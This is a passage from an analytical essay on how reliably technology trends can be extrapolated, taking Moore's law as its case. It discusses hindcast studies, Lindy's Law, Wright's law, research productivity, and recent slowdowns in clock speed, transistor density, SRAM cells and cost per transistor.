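By this line, a technology that improves as fast as the transistor should have a K of 0.40, well above the transistor's actual 0.24. With a record of the same length, such a technology would have a ten-year band of 18-fold either way with independent shocks and almost 50-fold with θ = 0.63. If its rate of improvement halved, its cost would take about 15 years to leave the narrower band. The transistor therefore makes extrapolation look more reliable than it would be for a typical technology improving that fast. Its cost fell unusually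 steadily for its speed, which is probably part of why people cite it.

### What other hindcasts have found

Few studies of technology forecasting test their methods on later data. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched the literature from 1990 to 2022 and found 5,498 records. Initial screening left 327, and only 25 of these met the final conditions, which included a test on data the researchers had held back when fitting their model. Tsai and colleagues found no generally superior method and wanted more evidence before concluding that machine learning beats older techniques.

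Many of the tests were small. A study of wireless technologies held back 4 of its 23 records for testing, and one of cotton yields in India held back 4 of 15. In several cases researchers proposed a new model, compared it with established ones and reported that the new one did better. Such results are weak evidence unless someone else repeats them on other data.

One of the 25 studies covers Moore's law itself. Zhang and colleagues fitted an exponential to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the forecast range. But four years may be too short to reveal a slowdown. The earlier calculation, although it was for the cost of transistors, suggests that the counts might well have stayed inside the range even if the rate of progress had halved in 2014.

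Sood and colleagues compared forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, including computer memory, displays and batteries. They built a model in which performance stays flat and then jumps. When they tested it on the last five years of data, it had smaller errors than both exponentials and S-curves. This fits the staircase that Burg and Ausubel saw in chip density. The yearly rate of improvement just before a forecast can therefore mislead, since a short window may contain only a jump or only a flat stretch.

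Meng and colleagues compared extrapolation with expert judgement for six energy technologies, including nuclear power, wind and solar modules. Projections from past data were closer overall to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts were, though both tended to predict slower falls than occurred. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many published projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar modules and batteries. Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

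The forecasts for energy technologies were too pessimistic, while Farmer and Lafond found slight optimism in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Both results can be right, because six related technologies can easily all beat their trends at once, for instance if governments subsidise several in the same years. But together they show that forecasters can't correct for a known bias by always adjusting their forecasts slightly in the same direction.

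Experts may be more useful if they are asked how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues collected such ratings from experts and used past data on similar technologies to turn them into likely rates of cost reduction. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Overlap is a lenient standard, because a wide enough range will always achieve it. The approach could still help with new technologies, which have no long record to extrapolate.

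*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended Farmer and Lafond's way of predicting errors to forecasts based on cumulative production instead of time. Across 51 products, the errors were again about as large as the model predicted, and neither kind of forecast was clearly better. The data overlap heavily with the earlier study's, so the result supports the method more than it adds new evidence.

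### Forecasting from age alone

Farmer and Lafond's model needs yearly data. Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that Astral Codex Ten applied to AI, needs only a trend's age, T, and gives it a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting at least t more years. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) derives the rule from a simple assumption about risk. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending each year, but nobody knows what that chance is. If the yearly risk is h, the trend survives t years with probability e^(−ht). If every value of h between zero and some maximum H is equally likely, the average chance of surviving t years is

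(1 − e^(−Ht)) / (Ht),

which is close to 1/(Ht) once t is large. Dividing the chance of surviving T + t years by the chance of surviving T years gives T/(T + t).

In this derivation, an old trend can deserve more confidence than a young one even though trends do not become sturdier with age. The forecaster learns from the old trend's survival that its yearly risk of ending was probably low all along.

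The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula with a different argument. If someone sees something at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that the moment falls in the first half, and so that the thing will last at least as long as it already has. Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95 percent range the rule gave. Of 313 world leaders in office on the same day, 94 percent had terms that fit the range.

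These successes are less impressive than they look because the predicted ranges are so wide, running from 1/39 of a thing's age to 39 times its age. For the musical *Cats*, the rule predicted a further run of between 100 days and 415 years. The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that anyone could have given a range that wide without any analysis.

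In a sequel with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) also found a gap in Gott's reasoning. The argument from a random moment is correct while the age is unknown. Once the forecaster learns the age, the answer depends on how long such things usually last, so the rule holds only if the forecaster knows of no typical lifespan. To illustrate this, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. The rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered two-to-one odds that it would not, with $1,000 at stake on each, and Gott declined. Caves would have won all six bets.

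Ord agrees that the rule can be right on average and still be a poor guide. If people applied it at every moment of every human life, half of their estimates would be too long and half too short. But they would tell infants to expect very short lives and 60-year-olds that they had an even chance of reaching 120. Similarly, a technology with a known physical limit becomes more likely to slow as it approaches that limit.

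The rule's forecast also depends on how the trend is defined. In 1975 components had been doubling yearly for 16 years, so under the rule that pace had an even chance of lasting until 1991. It ended almost immediately. If the trend is defined as exponential growth, whatever the rate, it continued for decades. If it is defined as the new two-year doubling, its age in 1975 was zero and the rule could not produce a useful forecast. Nor can the rule be used to predict whether a trend will stop completely or only slow down.

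Farmer and Lafond's formula has the opposite weakness. It gives the likely size of an error but has no separate term for the chance that a trend will break, because it assumes that the drift stays constant. The two are hard to use together, since a forecaster can be certain of a trend's age only by knowing that it is still going. A transistor trend that looks 37 years old could have slowed to half its old rate four or even eight years ago and stayed within its forecast band.

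## What kept Moore's law going

Neither Lindy's Law nor a random walk uses any information about why a trend has lasted. A forecaster who knows what sustained the trend can watch for that cause to weaken, instead of waiting years for a slowdown to show in the data. There are three main explanations for the long run of Moore's law, and each predicts a different way for it to end:

- Companies treated the law as a target and planned to meet it. Progress should then falter if they stop sharing a target or can afford to miss it.
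- The industry kept spending more on research and factories. Progress should then slow once that spending stops growing.
- Costs fell because manufacturers had made more and more transistors. Costs should then fall more slowly when production grows more slowly.

### A target that companies could plan around

Many writers describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. To shrink transistors, a chip maker needs new printing machines, purer chemicals and better test equipment from suppliers, who need years of notice. If they all expect a new generation of chips in two years, they prepare for that date, which helps to make it achievable.

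According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law to the rest of the industry because Intel could keep pace only if other companies developed materials and manufacturing equipment on the same schedule. Lécuyer adds that pursuing the law helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, so the company had a strong interest in maintaining the schedule.

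A self-fulfilling prophecy can't explain the early growth, though, because people began to speak of "Moore's law" only in the mid-1970s, when component counts had already been rising for about sixteen years. Moore later doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. By the mid-1980s people in the industry closely associated its pace with the law, and competition from Japan had done much to keep that pace steady.

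### The race for the 64-kilobit memory chip

In the early 1970s, chip makers used at least eleven competing types of circuit, and few firms made compatible products. Customers had to wait if the handful of companies able to make a new chip ran late. By the end of the decade, the industry had settled on standard processes and on one product, dynamic memory (DRAM), which almost every computer needed and customers chose mainly on price. This allowed newcomers to compete. From 1976 to 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran a joint research programme with five electronics companies, with the government paying about $250 million, or 40 percent of the cost.

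Most American firms, for example, tried to build the 64-kilobit memory chip with techniques they would need for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by quickly redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

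Memory chips get cheaper to make as volume rises, so the first company to sell a new generation can cut its price before rivals arrive. Latecomers have to match that price while their own costs are still high. An overly ambitious design is as risky as an overly cautious one, because if it ships late it has to sell at the same low prices. These risks pushed every company towards roughly the same schedule.

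But companies would have competed on price even if nobody had believed in Moore's law. Competition also does more to explain why they kept pace with each other than why they moved as fast as they did. If each generation of chips had taken five years to engineer, the same competition would probably have produced a five-year cycle.

### From the first roadmap to the last

The industry wrote down its schedule in 1992, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, organised the first national technology roadmap. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. By the end of the decade, industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

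The roadmap listed the dimensions and tolerances that chip makers would need for each coming generation, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. Equipment companies could see what to research and when customers would want the results. The 2001 edition, which Tuomi quotes, covered the years to 2016 and warned that most known techniques would approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years. The international series ended in 2016.

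Tuomi denies that the law drove any of this development. He argues that the industry worked under unusual economic conditions, in which supply rather than demand set the pace. The opposite had been true in the mid-1960s, when customers wanted so many different circuits that, as Moore recalled, engineers discussed how to make several hundred new types every week in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. Memory chips and microprocessors solved this problem because one design could serve many customers, and software developers paid most of the cost of adapting it. Chip makers could then spread their design costs over very large volumes.

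Tuomi is right that a target is useless without money and buyers. His evidence that the law was often inaccurate weakens the target explanation less, because a target can coordinate people even when they miss it. The 2001 roadmap is better evidence for his view. Its processor forecasts differed from its own definition of Moore's law, so its planners evidently followed their own judgment of the engineering rather than the law. The roadmaps probably helped suppliers be ready at the same time, but they did not set the long-run rate.

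The end of the roadmap series doesn't settle whether a shared target sustained progress. If it did, losing the target should have slowed progress. But companies may have given up the roadmap because progress had become harder, or because too few of them were still at the leading edge to need a common plan.

### An 18-fold rise in research

Whatever set the pace, keeping it up became much more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more, using the definition

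research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers.

They assumed that transistor counts doubled steadily every two years, which is a growth rate of 35 percent a year on the logarithmic scale. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world and divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment.

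This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. The journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also puts the increase at more than 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014, doubling every 40 days. Growth did not speed up, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18.

The size of the increase depends on which spending counts.

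| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory firms at half weight | 11-fold |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory firms at half weight | 26-fold |
| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold |

Intel's figure is weak evidence about the industry, because in 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the total research spending. The 8-fold estimate may be too low. Semiconductor patents fell from 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010, so this method leaves out most of Intel's later research, even though chips were still its main business.

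Duplicated work could also shrink the estimated increase in research effort. If doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.7 times as many ideas, because some researchers solve the same problems, useful effort rose about ninefold rather than 18-fold. That is still a large increase, given that the growth rate did not change.

The definition also treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether it adds two thousand transistors to a chip or two billion. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity *rose* about 165,000-fold over the same 43 years. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the relevant question for anyone extending an exponential trend.

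### If research budgets had stopped growing

A simple model shows what the trend might have looked like without the extra researchers. Suppose that each further doubling is harder than the last, so that

growth rate = k × S / N^β,

where S is the effective number of researchers, N is the transistor count, k is a constant and β measures how fast progress gets harder. The growth rate stays constant only if S grows as fast as N^β. With S growing at 0.068 a year and N at 0.347, β must be about 0.2.

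Now let S stop growing. N^β then rises in a straight line instead of exponentially, and after t years the growth rate is

0.347 / (1 + 0.068t).

The doubling time starts at two years, lengthens by about 1.6 months every year and reaches four years after about 15 years. Transistor counts grow 14-fold in the first decade and 80-fold in two decades, compared with 32-fold and about 1,000-fold if the doubling time stayed at two years. Growth slows gradually but has no ceiling. With the 8-fold estimate of research growth, the doubling time would take about 21 years to reach four years.

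The model assumes that the industry needed all those researchers. Budgets and transistor counts both rose throughout the period, so we can't tell from the data what smaller budgets would have achieved. Rival companies may have spent much of the money racing each other to the same result. Still, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell outside the chip industry, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in productivity growth.

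### Rock's law and the bill for factories

Research is only part of the cost. According to Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped finance Intel, the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years (the estimate mentioned earlier was three). From 1971 to 2014, doubling every four years would multiply the price of a factory by about 1,700, while doubling every two years would multiply transistor counts by about three million. Transistors could therefore keep getting cheaper even as factories became far more expensive, as long as each factory sold enough of them.

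The data that Lafond and colleagues used show how quickly sales grew. Over nearly four decades, the number of transistors made each year rose by 0.585 a year on the logarithmic scale, and their price fell by 0.498. Revenue is price times quantity, so it grew by

0.585 − 0.498 = 0.087,

or about 9 percent a year. That is slightly faster than the growth in research effort, so the industry could probably pay for most of its extra researchers without spending a much larger share of its income on them.

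Factories became harder to afford. Under Rock's law, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, a continuous growth rate of 0.173 a year, which is twice the growth rate of revenue. At those rates, the number of new factories that a fixed share of revenue can buy halves every eight years. The decline is slower if the price data exclude general inflation and Rock's law includes it, but factories still become harder to afford. Fewer companies could pay to stay at the leading edge, which gradually weakened the competition that had kept them on schedule.

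### Why Wright's law looks like Moore's law

Growing sales may have done more than pay the bills. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft costs that led to what is now Wright's law, the rule that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. As a formula,

cost = c × Z^(−b),

where Z is the total number of units ever made and c is a constant. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Workers may improve with practice, large factories may be more efficient, and companies that expect high sales have more reason to invest in research.

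The percentage varies widely between products. In Lafond and colleagues' data, costs fall with each doubling by 5 percent for wind turbines, 23 percent for solar modules, 38 percent for memory chips and 44 percent for transistors. Early studies suggested a typical fall of 20 percent, which Lafond and colleagues attribute to an unrepresentative sample.

The formula contains no dates, but it produces an exponential trend in time whenever production grows exponentially. Suppose that yearly production is q₀ × e^(gt), where g is its log growth rate. Adding up all production until year t gives

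Z(t) = (q₀ / g) × e^(gt),

so cumulative production grows at the same rate as yearly production. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost in year t = cost in year 0 × e^(−bgt).

On a logarithmic chart this is a straight line with a drift of −b × g. For transistors, b is 0.849 and g, the yearly growth in cumulative production, is 0.582, so the calculated drift is −0.494, compared with a measured drift of −0.498. For solar modules, the calculated and measured drifts are both −0.121.

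The same numbers would appear if lower costs raised production, so that agreement is not evidence that production lowers costs. Suppose transistor prices fell by 0.498 a year for reasons unrelated to sales, and each 1 percent fall in price led customers to buy about 1.17 percent more. Production would then grow by about 0.58 a year. Someone who plotted cost against cumulative production would find b close to 0.85 and might conclude that experience had made transistors cheaper.

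### What happens when production growth changes

The two laws give different forecasts only if production departs from its trend. The table applies Wright's law to transistors, starting from the growth rate in the data. The general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant yearly rate, gives roughly the figures in the top row whatever happens to production.

| Production from now on | Fall in cost after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
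|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 0.582 a year | 1.64-fold | 12-fold | 140-fold |
| Grows at half that rate | 1.55-fold | 5.6-fold | 21-fold |
| Stays at today's yearly level | 1.48-fold | 3.2-fold | 5.1-fold |

Even if production stopped growing, the laws would be hard to tell apart in the first year. Their forecasts would differ by about 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, while a typical yearly shock to transistor costs is 0.24. After ten years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of 27. A good test therefore needs an industry whose production growth changed sharply and didn't revert for several years, and such cases are rare in the data.

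Wright's law and Moore's law have performed similarly when tested on past data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules by hindcasting on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was not far behind. In the comparison by Lafond and colleagues described earlier, Wright's law had only a slight advantage, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

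Even this slight advantage overstates how well Wright's law forecasts, because the hindcasts by Lafond and colleagues used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. For transistors, knowing these figures only reduced the typical unexplained change in yearly cost from 0.240 to 0.226 on the logarithmic scale. For hard disks, the unexplained change was larger with Wright's law (0.364) than without it (0.314).

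One reason is that cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production. In the formula that Lafond and colleagues derived, if production grows by 10 percent a year with typical swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 2 points. This makes cumulative production almost indistinguishable from a time trend.

Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which Wright's law did far better than a time trend. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that companies had barely begun to produce. In another study, Magee and colleagues found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. That study measured experience by yearly patents, which are a poor substitute for production. Still, the two results together make it unlikely that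 production is the only cause.

Whether production itself lowers costs matters most to anyone who wants to change the trend. If it does, a government that buys enough transistors or solar modules to double cumulative production makes the next ones cheaper. If costs fall with time alone, the government has only bought more of them at today's price. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between cumulative production and cost as well established, but not the causal link.

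### Targets, budgets and sales

Anyone who thinks shared targets sustained Moore's law can watch whether chip makers and their suppliers still plan for the same dates, and how many companies compete at the leading edge. These may change before any slowdown in chip progress. But the changes are hard to interpret, because companies also revise their plans when their engineers expect slow progress.

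If growing research sustained the law, the figure to watch is research spending divided by researchers' wages. A budget that rises only as fast as wages pays for no additional people, which is enough to start a slowdown in the model above. Ten years after the number of researchers stops growing, transistor counts are only a factor of 2.3 below the old trend, a gap that ordinary variation could hide. A forecaster who tracks budgets and wages could therefore see a slowdown coming years before it is clear from transistor counts.

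Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production rather than revenue. Extending the transistor's cost trend by another ten years assumes that cumulative production will rise about 340-fold, although revenue needs to grow only 2.4-fold. The forecaster has to ask who would use that many transistors. Lafond and colleagues faced the same question about demand when they projected the price of solar modules. They assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate, while most published studies expected it to slow.

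For most of the history of Moore's law, these signs all pointed the same way because sales paid for research and factories, which led to cheaper chips, which in turn raised sales and made the next target believable. A long fall in revenue growth would be a bad sign for the trend under every explanation, but strong revenue growth is less informative about the cause. The recent growth in AI spending, for instance, pays for both more research and more production, so it could prolong the trend without showing which matters more.

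## Where Moore's law has slowed and where it has not

People have predicted the end of Moore's law almost since it was named. Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer quoted by The Chip Letter, joked that the end is always ten years away. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a similar joke that the end of optical lithography, the printing of chips with light, is always seven years away. The early forecasts of a physical limit were too pessimistic, one of them by a factor of at least a hundred. But some parts of the trend have since stopped or slowed so much that the old rates no longer give usable forecasts.

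### Limits that engineers passed

In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) calculated how small a transistor could get. The gate, the electrode that switches a transistor, sits on a thin layer of insulator, which has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks. They found that electrons would leak through a layer thinner than about 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They put the limit at 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. That was about a thousand times as many transistors per chip as in 1972, and the industry would reach it within a decade if the number doubled every year.

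Chips took almost three decades to reach the predicted limit, because the yearly doubling soon ended. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors on 217 square millimetres, or about 19 million per square centimetre, within the predicted range. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has almost 10 billion per square centimetre, 100 to 1,000 times the limit. Hoeneisen and Mead had stressed that their calculation covered only flat transistors insulated with silicon dioxide. Manufacturers later switched to other insulators, which work in thicker layers, and built transistors that stand up from the surface.

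Forecasts about lithography failed in a different way. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces them to a standard formula from optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In the late 1970s experts took k to be 1 and NA to be at most 0.167, and they doubted that factories could use wavelengths below 0.24 micrometres. These values give a limit of 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

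They ruled out larger lenses because a larger lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, which was about 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Chip makers wanted this depth to be three times the smallest feature, and

0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA

gives NA = 0.167.

All these assumptions except the wavelength proved wrong within about a decade. Nikon and Canon designed much larger lenses. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the feature itself, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better coatings and process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With both k and NA at 0.5, the limit is 0.24 micrometres. Meanwhile IBM had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, one of the expected replacements.

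By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected the industry to reach it in three or four years. In 2003 factories were making chips of the 90-nanometre (0.09-micrometre) generation, still with ultraviolet light. The formula was right throughout, but forecasters had treated the best equipment and working practices of their day as physical constants.

Moore made the same kind of mistake. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), he recalled estimating in the late 1960s that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometres would be too uneven to use. By 2003 the layers were a couple of nanometres thick. He had pictured atoms landing at random, but silicon dioxide forms by a chemical reaction that produces a very even layer.

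### How far a wrong limit moves the date

A tenfold error about a limit moves its date by only 3.3 doublings, as the section on S-curves showed. In general, if a forecaster puts a limit too low by a factor of F, the trend reaches the true limit later by

delay = doubling time × log₂ F.

The table gives the delay for three doubling times.

| Limit too low by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 18 months | Delay at 24 months | Delay at 33 months |
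|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 10 years | 13 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |

The last column uses the rate that Burg and Ausubel measured for transistor density. At that rate, a thousandfold increase from 1972 ends in 1999, which explains the date that Hoeneisen and Mead missed.

An error in a length matters more than the same error in a density, because density depends on the square of the length. Revising the optical limit from 1.44 to 0.2 micrometres, a factor of 7, left room for about 50 times as many components in the same area. Moore said in 2003 that feature sizes had for many years halved about every six years. At that pace, the revision postponed the date of reaching the limit by 17 years.

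The errors described so far are all underestimates, because people work out limits for the technology they know, and later inventions can only raise those limits.

People mostly retell the predictions of limits that failed, so this record doesn't show that limits never hold. Moore said in the same talk that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, and told the engineers that their job was "delaying forever". As an illustration, he had once extrapolated the chip industry's revenue and the world's economic output, and found that revenue would overtake output in 2017. He expected progress to slow gradually and thought another decade of it was "probably straightforward". He also suspected that chips could not run on much less than about one volt, though he said he had been wrong about many other limits. The voltage limit has largely held, and it ended the fastest-growing benefit of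 smaller transistors.

### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how engineers could shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor s, which is about 1.4 for one generation. The table shows what happens if they also lower the voltage by the same factor, and what happens if they can't.

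| Quantity | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 1/s | 1/s |
| Voltage, V | 1/s | 1 |
| Clock speed, f | s | s |
| Power per transistor | 1/s² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | s² | s² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | s² |

When voltage falls, each generation gives twice as many transistors that run 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. When voltage stays constant, the same step doubles the heat per unit of area, and designers would have to lower the clock speed by 30 percent each generation to keep the heat constant.

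The voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. To run at a lower supply voltage without losing speed, a transistor also has to switch on at a lower voltage. Lowering that threshold by about a tenth of a volt increases leakage roughly tenfold. Hoeneisen and Mead, whose density limit proved far too low, had put the minimum supply voltage for the smallest transistors at 0.7 volts. Processors still run at roughly 0.7 to 1.3 volts.

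The effect on clock speed was sudden. Intel's published speeds rose from 740 kilohertz for the 4004 in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz for the fastest Pentium 4 in 2004, doubling every 32 months. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. In 2024 its Core i9-14900KS could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, but at the old rate it would have run at more than 500 gigahertz. The doubling time since 2004 has been about 27 years.

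Moore's talk came less than two years before this break. He showed that processor performance had doubled about every 20 months since 1971, and he saw no sign of it slowing. If anything, it had recently sped up. But in the same talk he described leakage power as a "steep exponential" and power as a growing problem.

Performance kept improving after 2004, but less evenly, because additional cores and specialised circuits help only with some kinds of work.

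### Energy efficiency

Falling voltage also explains much of Koomey's law, the trend in computations per joule. Moore recalled that chips once ran on 12 volts, then on 5 and then on about 3. Because the energy per switching operation depends on the square of the voltage, going from 12 volts to 1.2 cuts that energy 100-fold even if nothing else changes, while going from 1.2 volts to 0.7 cuts it only about threefold.

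From the 1950s, computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years, with an R² above 0.98. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, reexamined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which cut the improvement per decade from 83-fold to 14-fold. The slowdown had therefore begun about ten years before Koomey's first paper on the trend appeared in 2010.

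Individual products can still beat the average. AMD improved the efficiency of its laptop processors 31.7-fold between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Laptops are idle most of the time, so designers can save a lot of energy by making idle chips use less. That source of improvement runs out once most of the energy goes into computing.

Landauer's principle sets a physical lower limit on the energy a computer uses to erase one bit. If energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, starting from the most efficient supercomputer of 2022, supercomputers would reach this limit in several decades. The date depends on how many bits each operation erases, and a tenfold error in that number would shift it by almost nine years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, would not face this limit.

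### Transistors per chip and per package

Until 2000 the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 24 months. Nvidia's largest processors are a good test of what has happened since, because their area has stayed close to 800 square millimetres. The machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so a single chip can hardly get bigger. Larger chips, one of the three sources of growth that Moore identified in 1975, have therefore nearly stopped contributing.

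| Nvidia processor | Year | Transistors per chip | Transistors per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 billion | 21.1 billion |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 billion | 54.2 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| B200 | 2024 | 104 billion | 208 billion |

The B200 joins two chips in one package, and they appear to software as a single processor. Between 2017 and 2024, the number of transistors per chip doubled about every three years, while the number per package doubled every 25 months, almost exactly Moore's 1975 rate.

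The number of transistors in a package is the better guide to what a buyer gets in one processor. But it is a poor measure of progress in making transistors, because a package can gain them simply by adding a second chip, which takes about twice as much silicon. The number also depends on how many chips engineers can join, power and cool, which is a different problem from shrinking transistors and will have its own limits.

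### Density and memory cells

Transistor density, which doesn't depend on chip size or the number of chips in a package, doubled about every 33 months up to 2013. The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, imply that density will grow much more slowly for the rest of this decade.

TSMC names each generation after a notional size. N2 is its 2-nanometre generation, which went into volume production in late 2025, and A14 is 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. No part of the chip is actually that small. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* lists these gains:

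| Generation | Production | Compared with | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, a variant of N2 | 1.07 to 1.10 times for a whole chip |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.2 times for a whole chip, 1.23 for logic |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times for logic |

From N2 to A13, the density of logic (the circuits that compute) rises by a factor of 1.23 × 1.06, or about 1.3, in about four years, which means it doubles roughly every ten years. At the old rate, density would have risen 2.7-fold in the same time. These are plans, and A16 has already slipped to 2027, but A14 looks well advanced. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers can now get a nearly final design kit for it.

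The gain for a whole chip is smaller than the gain for logic because not every part shrinks. TSMC's figure assumes a chip with 50 percent logic, 30 percent fast memory (SRAM) and 20 percent analogue circuits. SRAM takes up a lot of space on processors, and its cells had stopped shrinking. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.127 square micrometres in its 28-nanometre generation of 2011 to 0.021 in N5, its 5-nanometre generation of 2020, halving in area about every three and a half years. The cell then stayed at about 0.021 through N3 and N2, according to *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), an October report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技.

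IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) describes conference papers in which the densest memory from both Intel and TSMC packed 38.1 megabits into a square millimetre, with cells of 0.021 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had earlier listed a cell of 0.0175 square micrometres for N2, which would have ended the stall in 2025, but that figure was probably wrong. At 0.021 square micrometres, the cells fill 80 percent of the memory's area and supporting circuits take up the rest. Engineers can therefore raise density for a while by shrinking those circuits, even if the cell stays the same size.

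A14 should end the stall. TSMC is due to present the details at a conference on 12 December 2026, and IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports a cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres, about 19 percent smaller. This makes a visible difference to the whole chip. If logic takes 1/1.23 of its former area, memory takes 0.017/0.021 and analogue circuits don't shrink, a chip made in A14 has

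0.5 / 1.23 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.2 = 0.85

of its former area, a density gain of 1.18, close to TSMC's 1.2. Without the smaller memory cell, the gain would have been 1.10.

The long-run rate still looks poor. A 19 percent reduction between 2020 and 2028 corresponds to a halving every 26 years, or about every ten years if measured from N2 in 2025. After several flat years and one step down, the data can't show whether memory cells have resumed steady shrinking.

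### Cost per transistor

For Moore's original argument, cost matters more than density. Moore said in a 2003 talk that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar over 35 years. This is a factor of five million, or a halving every 19 months. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, finds that manufacturing cost, as opposed to selling price, fell by an average of 20 to 30 percent a year, with the qualification "while it lasted". At those rates, the cost halves every 23 to 37 months. Average prices can fall faster than manufacturing costs because buyers shift towards products with cheap transistors. Moore noted that transistors in memory chips cost about a tenth of the average.

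If yields stay the same, cost per transistor changes from one generation to the next by

rise in wafer cost / rise in density.

When a new generation doubled density and each wafer cost 40 percent more to process, the cost per transistor fell by 30 percent. TSMC's A14 has only 1.2 times the density of its N2, so if A14 wafers cost over 20 percent more to process, each transistor becomes more expensive. For the cost per transistor to fall by even 20 percent a year over the roughly three years between the two generations, an A14 wafer would have to cost 39 percent less to process than an N2 wafer.

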